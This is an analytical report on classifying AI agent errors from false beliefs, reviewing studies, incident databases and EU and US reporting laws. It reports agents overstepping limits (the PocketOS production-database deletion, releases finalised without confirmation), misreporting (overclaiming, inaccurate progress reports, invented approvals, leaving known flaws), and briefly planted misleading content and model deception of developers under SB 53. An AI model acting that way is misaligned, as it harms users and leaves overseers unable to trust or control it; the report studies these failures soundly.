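These are shares of all runs, including successful ones, so they can't be compared with the shares of failed runs in the test studies. The categories also describe only what the agent visibly did, not why. An agent that edits the wrong file because it misunderstood the project would be counted as making an unrequested change, just like one that understood the project and overreached. Nanda and colleagues aimed for at least 80% of the model's flags to be correct, so up to a fifth could be false alarms.

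Their system, Wink, also reads runs in the background and sends the agent a correction when it detects misbehaviour. A language-model judge found that agents recovered in 91% of cases where they were given one correction. This result isn't directly comparable with the seemingly much worse responses in the study of agent teams, because the judge counted a recovery if the misbehaviour stopped and the agent made clear progress over the next 15 steps. An agent can stop rereading the same file and still hold the belief that made it do so. In a randomised comparison, developers with Wink had to step in only 4.2% less often than those without it.

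Logs that developers have made public come closer to measuring beliefs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In 11.56% of episodes the agent had misdiagnosed the code or the state of the system, and in 26.95% it had misread what the developer wanted. Both are false beliefs, and because one episode can have both labels, together they account for between 27% and 39% of episodes. The most common complaint, at 38.33%, was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint, which need not involve a false belief.

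When agents misdiagnosed the project, the most common cause (41%) was acting before gathering enough information. That is close to what someone filing this kind of record would call a wrong assumption. But the causes are the weakest part of the data. Two human experts gave the same cause labels to only 65% of a sample, and for 27% of all episodes the log did not show the cause.

The method also misses any false belief that the developer either did not notice or fixed without mentioning it. A programmer who reads each change as it arrives will notice many false beliefs, but nobody was reading the refund agent's decisions as it made them.

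Two qualitative accounts suggest that such silent errors do occur in production, though neither gives a rate. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of postmortems from a single agent system. Thousands of tests had prevented none of the new kinds of incident, and the best detector was a person reading the output. In one class of incident, every component of the pipeline worked, but the pipeline produced fluent, plausible reports about things that had not happened. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We may be flying blind'*, describes research at Amazon Web Services on agents that reason for too long without checking their environment. Their assumptions about the state of a system drift away from reality, and they then issue commands based on those assumptions.

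### From test runs to deployments

The distribution of failures depends on the tasks and systems studied. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore warns against treating the results of an earlier study, in which agents completed roughly half their tasks, as a base rate for a production repository. The same warning applies to Terminal-Bench, where the best of the 21 systems passed 45% of the time. Hard tasks expose gaps in competence, so a deployer who gives agents only routine work should see fewer failures of that kind. False beliefs could then make up a larger share of a smaller number of failures, though this is a guess. The share in deployment could therefore be higher or lower than in these studies.

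The test studies provide very little evidence about missed escalations. The runs that Wang and colleagues examined had no human participants to consult, although 12 of the 95 were labelled "fail to ask for clarification". In the public coding logs, Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in only 11 of 16,118 episodes, but these were among the most harmful. Most involved an agent that overstepped an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation.

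Stale guidance is also hard to find in tests, because test tasks usually come with files made for the purpose. An exception is *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested a financial research agent that has to find the right company filings. The agent attempted the same 18 questions seven times, and in six of those runs it read a filing from the wrong period for one company, Amazon. On a separate set of questions, it once read the annual report for 2024 when the report for 2025 was in the same search results.

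Failure counts can easily hide errors that start with a false belief. Galeone and colleagues sorted 20 failed attempts by who would have to fix the problem. They assigned 13 to whoever writes the agent's instructions, four to the model, three to its tools and none to its data. They counted the agent's use of an outdated report as a problem with the instructions, because the remedy was to tell the agent to check the period. They also gave the same runs to four language models that had not seen their analysis. The models nearly always identified the same fault, but 66 of their 80 labels blamed the agent's model and only one blamed its instructions. A deployer who saw only the totals could not tell that the agent had used an old document.

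The test runs also had few lasting effects. In 92 of the 95 team runs, no action reached a shared or outside system. The studies can therefore show how a false belief starts and persists, but they provide almost no evidence of how often it leads to harm.

### Do newer models fail differently?

The coding study used models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team runs also come from collections published in 2025, although the analysis of them is from late 2026. Models have improved a great deal since 2025. The evidence on newer models is mixed, and none of it repeats the earlier measurements.

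Some evidence points to a lack of competence. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, examined 6,028 failed runs by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks. The most common failures were wrong factual answers, faulty algorithms and code that broke existing tests, which the researchers attribute to a "capability gap". But these labels describe how a run ended. A wrong answer may have started with a false premise earlier in the run, and the researchers did not look for one. Annotators also agreed less than in the coding study, with a kappa of 0.66 between two people and 0.51 between the model that did most of the labelling and the human standard. When Shi and colleagues checked the hardest candidate tasks for a new benchmark, they rejected about a third because the tasks were broken.

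Other failures may involve no false belief because the agent knew about the problem. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers 800 research runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, is labelled "Uncorrected-SelfAware", which suggests that the agent recognised a flaw and left it in place. If the label is accurate, correcting the agent's beliefs would not have helped much in those runs. The second most common pattern was overclaiming, at 78.1%.

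In everyday coding, false beliefs about the project seem to account for a smaller share of agent failures than they used to. Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message. The share of objections about wrong diagnoses fell, while the share about broken constraints and inaccurate progress reports rose. The developers and their tools also changed over this period, so better models may be only part of the reason.

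*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in any of these studies. The models controlled a simulated robot in kitchen tasks that required finding something out first, such as what was in a drawer or which parcel was heavier or lighter than the rest. The study used fixed rules, with no human or model annotator, to trace each unmet requirement to the earliest error that the agent had not repaired. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest category was missing evidence, meaning that the agent had never looked, at 38% to 41% of failures. Failures to carry out a suitable action accounted for 19% to 23%.

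Missing evidence was the most common cause of failure, as expected, because Liu and colleagues designed the tasks to hide information. Many of these failures also came from agents that gave up or ran out of time rather than believed something false. The closest match to a wrong assumption is an agent that committed an object to its final place before seeing what it needed to decide correctly, and this explained only 9% to 11% of failures. Still, current models do make this error, even when a check is available. In the parcel task, the agents had a balance but boxed most of the wrongly chosen parcels before any weighing could have shown whether those were the odd ones.

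## What do today's incident databases and reporting laws capture?

Incident records should show how often agents' false beliefs cause harm at work, but so far they mostly don't. Public databases depend on what companies and journalists publish, and have no field for what an AI system believed. Reporting laws in the EU, California and New York apply to a narrow set of organisations and, with few exceptions, only to serious harm. These laws probably wouldn't require a report on the Amazon outage linked to an outdated wiki, let alone on an agent that read an old policy but got a refund right by luck.

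### How the public databases collect entries

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which includes the Gemini CLI case. Editors review each event before adding it. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counts more than 1,200 harms and near misses since the database opened in November 2020, including 279 added in 2025 as of October. These figures count entries, and one entry can cover several events if the press reported them as a single story. Hoffmann warns that the database over-represents attention-grabbing cases because it depends on journalism.

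The database's annotators try to record causes. They use two classification schemes, which Perset and colleagues describe. One has 70 criteria, mostly about the system, the sector, the people involved and the harm. The other has 18 and covers the system's goals, its methods and the causes of its failure. But annotators have to infer the cause from public information. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, for which the recorded cause is "distributional bias". Readers can't tell from that label whether, for instance, the developer had given poor instructions to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. Similarly, a deployer couldn't tell from a label such as "wrong output" whether an agent had read an old document or made a guess.

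The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds its cases automatically in news from reputable outlets, and software writes much of each entry. Perset and colleagues have also proposed a common form that anyone could use to submit a case. They started with 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes and kept 29, of which seven are compulsory:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
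- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity, which can be as low as "hazard";
- the type of harm.

The third item is the only required question about causes. Its options include "direct cause", "contributing factor", "overreliance and intentional misuse" and "human error", and a submitter can select several and add an explanation. Two people reporting the Amazon outage could both be right even if one might tick "human error" and the other "contributing factor".

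The form has no obvious place to report an outdated document. The section on data and input contains only one question, about the data developers used to train the system. A company wiki that an agent consults while working is not training data, so the submitter would have to mention it in the free text, where it is hard to count. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may want more detail about causes from organisations with privileged access.

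AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, collects weaknesses in AI systems, whether or not they have hurt anyone, and sorts them by whether they concern security, ethics or performance. It suits flaws that many users of a model share, rather than problems specific to one business, such as a shop's outdated returns policy.

According to Ezell and colleagues, none of these three databases contains the activity logs, system details and information about tools that an investigator would need. Submission is voluntary, and companies have good reasons not to publish logs that contain customers' data.

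### The OECD entry on PocketOS

The OECD entry on the PocketOS deletion shows what this means for a well-publicised case.

| Field | What the entry contains | What an investigator would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Title | An AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups in 9 seconds | What the agent thought it was deleting |
| Summary | The agent acted after "misinterpreting a routine task"; a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" followed | The false belief, the evidence for it, and the later recovery of the data |
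| Reason for calling it an incident | Actual harm to property and to communities that rely on the service | Any account of the cause |
| AI principles | Safety; robustness and digital security | Which safeguard was missing or failed |
| Industries | Real estate; IT infrastructure and hosting | The customers' actual business, which was mainly car rental |
| Affected stakeholders | Business; consumers | How many, and how badly |
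| Harm types | Economic or property; reputational | The size of the loss |
| Business function | ICT management and information security | Whether anyone had authorised the agent to delete data |
| AI system task | Content generation; goal-driven organisation | Which tools and credentials the agent used |

The entry describes the agent's mistake only as "misinterpreting a routine task", which suggests that the agent misunderstood its task rather than guessed wrong about the deletion. A deployer who relied on the entry might rewrite the agent's task instructions, but it would be better to make the agent look up a storage volume before deleting it, or to remove its ability to delete.

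"Real estate" also looks like a mistake. The software that classified the case may have labeled PocketOS a property business because of the word "rental."

The OECD entry works mainly as an index. It links to press articles that could lead an investigator to the founder's post. Even a better summary could not have shown what the agent believed at the time, because the trace is unpublished.

### Two schemes designed for agents

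The Agent Incident Registry comes closer to what a deployer would want. Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, runs it and classifies cases with its own taxonomy, so the company has a commercial interest in how people understand these risks. Each record has a permanent number and must include at least one retrieved source, with a word-for-word quotation that confirms the event. A curator reviews the classification and must explain any change in writing.

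The registry records how much autonomy the agent had, what triggered the event, whether a safeguard was present and held, and whether the agent acted itself or a person acted on its output. That last field would fit the Amazon incident, in which an engineer followed an AI tool's advice. One of the four classes of record, "safety failure", covers events that no attacker triggered. A separate field records whether anyone suffered real harm, so a harmless failure can qualify. The registry describes no field for the false belief or the document it came from, although a curator could put both in the description.

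The registry also records only disclosed events. By its own account, its counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked" and can't provide failure rates for deployed agents.

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, propose a much fuller report for cases in which someone attacks an agent. They drew on 23 experts from universities and industry. Their list includes:

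- the agent's messages and written reasoning;
- the origin and version of any outside data it used;
- what it read from and wrote to memory;
- the tools it could use and those it did use;
- the autonomy its designers allowed and the autonomy it actually exercised;
- the chain of people and agents that delegated the task.

They suggest that the description of the agent could also be used for incidents without an attacker. The field for data versions would show that the refund agent had read version 3 of the returns policy. Someone would still have to record that version 4 was in force and that the agent had misread the approval limit.

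Pustozerova and colleagues also advise that standardised reports avoid narrative text, because it can expose private or confidential details. They prefer categories broad enough that many reports fall into each one. This is sensible for shared data, but it leaves out the specifics of a false belief. A shop can work out which rule to rewrite from "the agent thought the $250 limit applied to each item", but not from a category such as "wrong assumption". One solution is for the deployer to keep the full sentence and share only the category.

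### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act puts the main reporting duty on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer that builds its own agent can therefore also be a provider.

High-risk systems include certain regulated products, as well as systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 73* page, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, lists three deadlines. The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that affects people in several member states. The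 provider may submit an incomplete report first and complete it later. Since July 2026, some providers report to the European Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include most companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not require reporting of anything less. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) considers damage to property serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Under the same guidance, a loss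 of essential infrastructure records is irreversible if nobody can reliably restore them. The PocketOS deletion would not meet this test even if car rental were critical infrastructure, because the hosting company recovered the data.

An incident could still be reportable if a person acted on the AI's advice. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image, a physician then makes the wrong decision, and this counts as indirect harm from the system. But the draft excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users", and Amazon blamed a user error. A provider and an authority could easily disagree about whether an engineer who follows a tool's bad advice fits the example or the exclusion. The question probably wouldn't arise in the Amazon case, because a tool that advises engineers on a shopping site doesn't appear to be high-risk, and the outage was temporary.

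Deployers who identify a serious incident must also report it, immediately telling the provider and then the importer or distributor and the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This order makes sense if the fault is in the product. But if the agent followed an outdated document, the deployer has most of the evidence, and the provider may never have seen the document.

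The provider's duty to report under Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the July amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for the deployer's duties. So for now, the deployer's corresponding duty to tell the provider is not in force.

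After a serious incident, the law requires the provider to investigate and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance mentions configuration changes and modified log files. The rule matters for stale guidance because people naturally replace an outdated policy file at once, which removes the best evidence of what the agent read unless somebody keeps a copy. It isn't clear whether a deployer's own document would count as part of "the AI system concerned".

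### The root-cause requirement for general-purpose models

The EU separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Most of the detail is in Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Ezell and colleagues quote the Code's third draft, which called for "a root cause analysis", including the model's outputs and "the factors that contributed to their generation". The final Code of July 2025 still includes a root-cause analysis among the items to report.

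This is the closest that any of these laws comes to requiring companies to report a false belief. An outdated wiki page in the model's input could well be a factor that contributed to an output. But the draft did not explain how to do the analysis or what information to use. The Commission has since added a reporting form, published on 4 November 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies somewhat more candid.

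The requirement still applies only after serious harm, and it falls on the model's developer. If a shop's agent read an old file, the developer could analyse the model's output but would need the shop's help to learn that the file was old.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Three of the four kinds of incident in the law involve actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.

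The fourth kind of incident does not have to involve injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A law can therefore require reports about how a system behaved even when nobody was hurt. California does this for deception but not for honest mistakes, which is understandable because a model that deceives its developer is much more alarming than one that relies on an outdated wiki.

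From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Neither state's law puts this duty on a company merely because it uses an agent, so the shorter deadline would make no difference for the shop or for PocketOS.

### Two cases compared

The Amazon outage and the invented shop's refund of 10 June, both discussed below, would test any of these schemes. The refund was correct although the agent relied on the old policy.

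| Scheme | Who reports | Amazon outage | Harmless refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone; editors rely mostly on news | Eligible, because the press covered it | Perhaps eligible as a near miss, but nobody outside would know |
| OECD monitor | Software that searches the news | Eligible if the disruption counts as harm to property | A hazard at most, and not in the news |
| AVID | Volunteers | Poor fit, because the flaw was in one company's wiki | Poor fit for the same reason |
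| Agent Incident Registry | Anyone with a public source | Eligible if the tool was an agent | Eligible only if the shop published it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Almost certainly not | No |
| EU Code, Commitment 9 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Almost certainly not | No |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | No | No |

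The legal categories have little to do with the cause of the failure, as Amazon's case shows. Amazon may have built the tool as well as used it, which would make it both developer and deployer, but it would still have had nothing to report.

### Errors that luck made harmless

A harm threshold selects cases by their outcome. The refund agent's belief about the returns window was just as false on 10 June as on 21 June, but only the second refund would meet the threshold. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly complain that, because Article 73 is "triggered by harm", a successful attack on an agent need not be reported if it does no serious damage.

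How much this matters depends on what the records are for. Suppose agents make errors A and B 10,000 times each, and that A leads to reportable harm once in 1,000 times and B once in 10. A register of harms would contain 10 cases of A and 1,000 of B. Readers could correctly conclude that B does more damage, but they would be badly misled if they used these counts to judge how often agents make each error, because the two are equally common.

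The register would also be slow. On average, the first kind of error would occur about 1,000 times before anyone had to report it, and any of those earlier cases could have revealed the outdated file. This delay is the strongest reason to record harmless errors. It probably affects false beliefs more than failed commands, which often produce an error message.

Lowering the threshold would not be enough. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, the OECD has a category for hazards, and the Agent Incident Registry treats harm separately. All three would still miss the refund of 10 June because nobody noticed anything to submit. To notice the error, somebody at the shop would have to compare the version the agent read with the version in force.

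### Why regulators want few reports

A good argument for keeping mandatory reports rare is that an authority that had to read about every misjudged refund might overlook a more serious report about a patient. The European Commission writes in its draft guidance that the focus on serious incidents has "an important filtering function", because without it authorities would receive information about incidents that need no action or attention from them.

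The coding study by Zhao and colleagues supports the Commission's position, since even most successful runs contained an error. If deployed agents perform similarly, a duty to report every harmless error would cover most successful tasks, and no authority could read so many reports. Companies would also have a reason to look for errors less carefully, since each one they found would add paperwork.

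But this argument is about what to report to an authority. A shop can record that its agent read version 3 of a policy without telling the government, and EU law already partly separates recording from reporting. Article 72 of the AI Act, as given in Osborne Clarke's redline, requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, including data from deployers. This duty applies whether or not there has been any harm. As part of this monitoring, a provider could count the times its agents relied on superseded documents, and report to the authorities only if that reliance led to something serious.

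It is uncertain whether providers will do so. The monitoring is meant to check compliance with the Act's requirements, which don't include counting false beliefs. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. The duty also covers only high-risk systems, so it would not apply to the shop or PocketOS, and probably not to Amazon's engineering tool.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. They found that fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. In most places, then, a deployer that wants a record of harmless errors will have to design and keep its own.

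## How should an upstream error be classified?

A deployer that keeps its own record of errors needs categories that two people would apply in the same way. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann described in 2000. As Ezell and colleagues summarise it, HFACS has four levels of causes:

- organisational influences, such as a company's processes;
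- unsafe supervision, such as planning an inappropriate operation;
- preconditions for unsafe acts, such as conditions in the environment;
- unsafe acts, such as errors of skill.

An investigator looks for causes at every level, not just the pilot's mistake. In the refund example, the unsafe act is the $480 payment, and one precondition is that the agent could still open the old returns policy. A supervisor may have let the agent pay refunds without anyone reviewing a sample of them, and the shop may have no procedure for withdrawing old policies. If the shop fixed only the agent, a new employee could still follow the next outdated policy.

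### System, context and cognition

HFACS describes what people do, so its lowest level needs the most adaptation for software. Ezell and colleagues keep the idea of a chain of causes but sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

System factors come from the agent's development and stay the same wherever it works. They include training data, learning methods, the harness and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives with every request. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use and cover how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information it could reach. Cognitive errors are flaws in observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution. They are closest to the incident, but system and contextual factors cause them.

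The coding assistant that had to add Stripe payments to a web application could go wrong in any of the four functions:

- Observation: it overlooks an existing endpoint, an address at which the application accepts requests, and plans a duplicate.
- Understanding: it misunderstands what subscription plans involve.
- Decision-making: it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe's ready-made elements are safer.
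- Action execution: it leaves out error handling as it writes the code.

The misunderstanding about subscriptions is clearly a false belief. Overlooking the endpoint leads to one, because the assistant then plans as if the endpoint did not exist. The other two errors need not involve a false belief.

Stale guidance falls under two categories in this scheme. Ezell and colleagues list outdated information as a contextual factor, which would cover the old returns policy, and "incorrect assumptions" as a source of errors in understanding, which would cover the agent's belief that the policy was current. They accept such overlaps and advise analysts to choose whichever category best helps them find a fix. That is good advice for repairing a single system, but it makes it harder to count errors by category, because two analysts may reasonably classify the same error differently.

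Missed escalation fits less well, because none of the cognitive errors in their detailed list is a failure to ask a person. The closest is "insufficient consideration of alternative courses of action", which would also cover many choices unrelated to asking.

### Guesses, inventions and misplaced trust

More recent taxonomies make finer distinctions among false beliefs. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested agents on copies of workplace services such as Slack and Google Calendar, then used a language model to label 4,032 runs with 31 types of error. The labeling instructions distinguish guessing without checking (an "assumption error") from asserting invented facts as known truth (a "hallucination"), and they have a separate label for an agent that forgets what it has already done.

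Pysklo and colleagues give an example of a hallucination in which an agent opened a message channel in Slack, received its identifier, and two steps later used a different identifier that it had made up. They illustrate "parameter errors" with another run, in which an agent had to give a task high priority in the project tool Linear. The agent asked the service which values were allowed, got nothing back, and guessed 3 when the right value was 2. The label correctly describes the faulty request, but anyone who wanted to prevent a repeat would also need to know that the agent had guessed.

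Guesses and inventions call for different remedies. A required lookup would stop many guesses, while a rule that every stored fact must have a source would catch many inventions. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, since an agent that guesses a priority value of 3 may then write "priority 3 means high" in its notes. To distinguish them, a coder can ask whether the agent presented the claim as something it had observed or been told.

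Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, use a broader category, "false assumption". It is one of seven categories, and a single run can have several. Their examples show how much it covers:

- An agent that writes database queries assumes that every table has a column called "created_at".
- An agent fills in a form with a made-up name and email address, although its instructions forbid inventing personal information.
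- An attacker poses as an agent's owner in a new channel, and the agent carries out privileged commands without verifying the claim.

Only the database example is a plain unchecked guess. Wang, Bai and colleagues say that the form-filling agent assumed placeholder details were acceptable, but a coder could just as easily classify this as a broken instruction. In the impostor case, someone else planted the belief on purpose. A deployer would respond to the first error by having the agent look up the table, to the second by enforcing the instruction, and to the third by authenticating the owner. The deployer could not work out which of these to do from a single count of "false assumptions".

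*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang et al., 2026) describes a narrower category, "trusting unverified user reports," identified by varying how simulated users behaved and studying the agents' resulting failures. In these failures, a user describes the state of a device imprecisely, and the agent accepts the description instead of using an available diagnostic tool. The refund agent would make this error if it took a customer's word for the delivery date without opening the order record.

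Xie and colleagues use the word "available" to exclude failures in which the information was missing, so they do not blame an agent for skipping a check it could not have made.

### A test for each class

The three classes of upstream error need tests that a coder can apply to a record of the run. The tests must also distinguish these classes from four other categories that look similar from outside.

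| Class | What the coder has to show | How it might look in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption | The belief was false, and the agent skipped a check that it could have made | The agent applies the $250 limit to each item without asking staff |
| Stale guidance | The source was once valid, no longer was, and the agent followed it as current | The agent applies version 3 of the policy |
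| Missed escalation | A stated rule or evident uncertainty called for a person, and the agent went on alone | The agent pays $480 without approval |
| Invention | The agent asserted something as known that none of its inputs supported | The agent writes that a manager approved the refund, but no manager had replied |
| Misreading | The right information was in the agent's input, and the agent got it wrong or dropped it | The agent opens version 4 and notes a window of 40 days |
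| Malicious instruction | Somebody planted content to mislead the agent | The customer's message includes a fake notice of a 90-day window |
| Deliberate rule-breaking | The agent had the rule right and broke it | The agent writes that $480 needs approval, then pays anyway |

When a coder classifies an error as a wrong assumption, they should name the check the agent could have made. "The agent should have been more careful" is not enough, because one can say it after any failure. At PocketOS, the agent could have looked up the storage volume before deleting it. The Linear agent is a harder case because it tried to check and got no answer. Its uncertainty was evident by then, so if a person was available to ask, its guess was closer to a missed escalation. If an agent has no way to check and no sign that anything is wrong, its false belief belongs in none of the three classes, and the useful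 response is to give it a way to check.

Whether an error is a wrong assumption or a misreading can depend on the exact wording of a document. If the shop's rule is worded only as "refunds above $250", the agent made a wrong assumption to fill a gap. If the wording includes "the total refund", the agent misread the rule. Similarly, Gemini CLI's false belief about the folder was a misreading if the harness returned an error message, and a wrong assumption if it returned nothing.

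Whether an error counts as stale guidance depends on the source's history. A policy that was wrong when it was written is a false document, and replacing it with its latest version might not help. The coder should also check whether the agent could have told the document's age from a date, a version number or a withdrawal notice. The answer does not change the class, but it affects who should fix the problem.

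*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates "insufficient context", where essential information never reached the model, from "context miss", where the agent overlooked information it had. The refund case is insufficient context if only version 3 reached the agent, and a context miss if both versions did. In either case, version 3 would also fit another of the paper's categories, "wrong context", which covers the use of irrelevant, invalid or misleading material.

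Missed escalation is the class most open to hindsight, because almost any failure could have been avoided if the agent had asked someone. But an agent that asked about everything would be useless, so the coder should either quote the rule that required human involvement or point to the step where the uncertainty was visible, such as where the agent expressed doubt or two sources disagreed. In their study of agent teams, Wang and colleagues found 14 runs in which an agent only voiced uncertainty, for example by writing "please verify", and no other agent acted on it. Those teams had no human members, but in a company such runs would be good places to look for missed escalations.

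A coder should classify a breach as deliberate only if there is evidence that the agent understood the rule correctly. The agent's written reasoning can provide some evidence of this, although it may not reflect what produced the action. Without such evidence, the coder should write "unknown". Calling every unexplained breach a misunderstanding would make the agent look safer than the evidence supports.

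### Why one label is not enough

Two accidents can look alike but need different repairs. Ezell and colleagues cite an example in which the same self-driving vehicle crashes twice, causing similar injuries. The first crash happens after another car brakes unexpectedly, and the second happens after the vehicle misidentifies a stop sign. A coarse classification could record the same harm and the same technical cause for both.

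A single label can cover several kinds of upstream error. Wang and colleagues labelled 44 failed runs "incorrect verification", meaning that an agent checked something and wrongly approved it. The errors behind those approvals were of five kinds: 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, six corrupted handoffs between agents, four misread observations and two defective task descriptions. The verifier would have had to check where a claim came from to catch a fabrication, and compare the team's task with the user's original request to catch a corrupted handoff.

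A single label also forces the coder to choose one error when there were several. In 34 of the 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure.

Their answer was a record with 38 fields. A deployer could start with five, written down separately:

- Onset: the earliest step at which the error appears.
- Basis: what the belief rested on, such as a document, a user's statement, an earlier note or a guess.
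- Contrary evidence: what contradicted the belief, and what the agent did with it.
- Missed check: the lookup or question that would have exposed the error.
- Outcome: what happened, including "no harm".

Wang and colleagues use four values for contrary evidence: the agent acted on it, acknowledged it without acting, received it but never mentioned it, or never saw it. Recording when the evidence arrived would also be useful. Of the 68 runs with contrary evidence, 32 already contained it when the error began. In the other 36, it arrived too late to prevent the error, though the agent could still have corrected itself.

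The class then follows from the other fields. If the record includes the basis and the missed check as well as the label, a reader who disagrees with "wrong assumption" can use them to choose another class.

### Coding the refund, Amazon and PocketOS

The table applies these fields to the invented refund and two of the real incidents, with extra rows for the belief itself and for anything that called for a human decision.

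| Field | Refund: returns window | Refund: approval limit | Amazon | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Customers have 30 days | The $250 limit applies to each item | The tool's advice was right (Amazon did not say what it was) | The deletion would affect only the test environment |
| Onset | The agent reads version 3 | The agent compares $240 with the limit | Probably when the tool used the wiki | Unknown, but no later than the deletion request |
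| Basis | A superseded policy | A guess | An outdated wiki, perhaps with an inference added | A guess, by the agent's later account |
| Contrary evidence | Version 4, if the agent received it | None known | Unknown | Unknown, because the earlier trace is unpublished |
| Missed check | Comparing the version with the one in force | Asking a member of staff | Unknown | Looking up the volume |
| Call for a person | None | The rule on refunds above $250 | An engineer was already involved | No literal rule, but nobody had requested a deletion |
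| Outcome | A late refund | A refund without approval | An outage | Lost production data, later recovered |
| Class | Stale guidance | Wrong assumption, leading to missed escalation | Stale guidance, provisionally | Wrong assumption, arguably missed escalation, and an unrequested action |

The refund takes two columns because the agent held two false beliefs, and neither caused the other. The missed escalation followed from the belief about the limit, so it does not get its own column, but the record should show the connection. If the shop counted that belief and the missed escalation as independent errors, it might order two fixes when a clearer rule would be enough.

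Correcting either belief might have stopped the payment, but the shop should still fix both, because the next late request may be for $100.

The Amazon incident's classification is provisional because the tool may have added its own conclusion to the information in the wiki. If so, the error was at least partly a wrong assumption, and updating the wiki might not prevent another. Where evidence is missing, a coder should write "unknown" instead of choosing the most likely explanation.

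The PocketOS record also needs an entry outside the three classes, because a single label would leave out either the agent's guess or the deletion it made without being asked.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the refund agent never opens a policy, guesses that the window is 14 days, and happens to be right. Its belief is unsupported, so it counts as an upstream error, but it is true, so it isn't a wrong assumption. Recording correct guesses along with wrong ones would show how often the agent's guesses are wrong. But agents take many things for granted, and a coder who flagged every unsupported belief would flag every run. A reasonable limit is to record only the unsupported beliefs that led to a high-stakes or irreversible action.

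The refund of 10 June was correct despite the agent's false belief. Every field in its report except the outcome should read as it would for a harmful refund under the old policy. A coder can fill in the outcome last so that it doesn't influence the other fields. Xie and colleagues took a similar precaution in a check of 150 failed runs. Before seeing the automatic verdict on a run, their human annotators identified the agent's mistaken turn, the rule that applied and a better option that was open at the time.

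Bi and colleagues would leave out the 10 June error. They look for the "decisive" error, defined as the one that best explains the bad outcome, and point out that capable agents often repair early mistakes. Marking the first mistake in every run could draw attention to trivial ones. That is a good reason to separate an error's onset from its effect, but not to omit harmless errors from the record.

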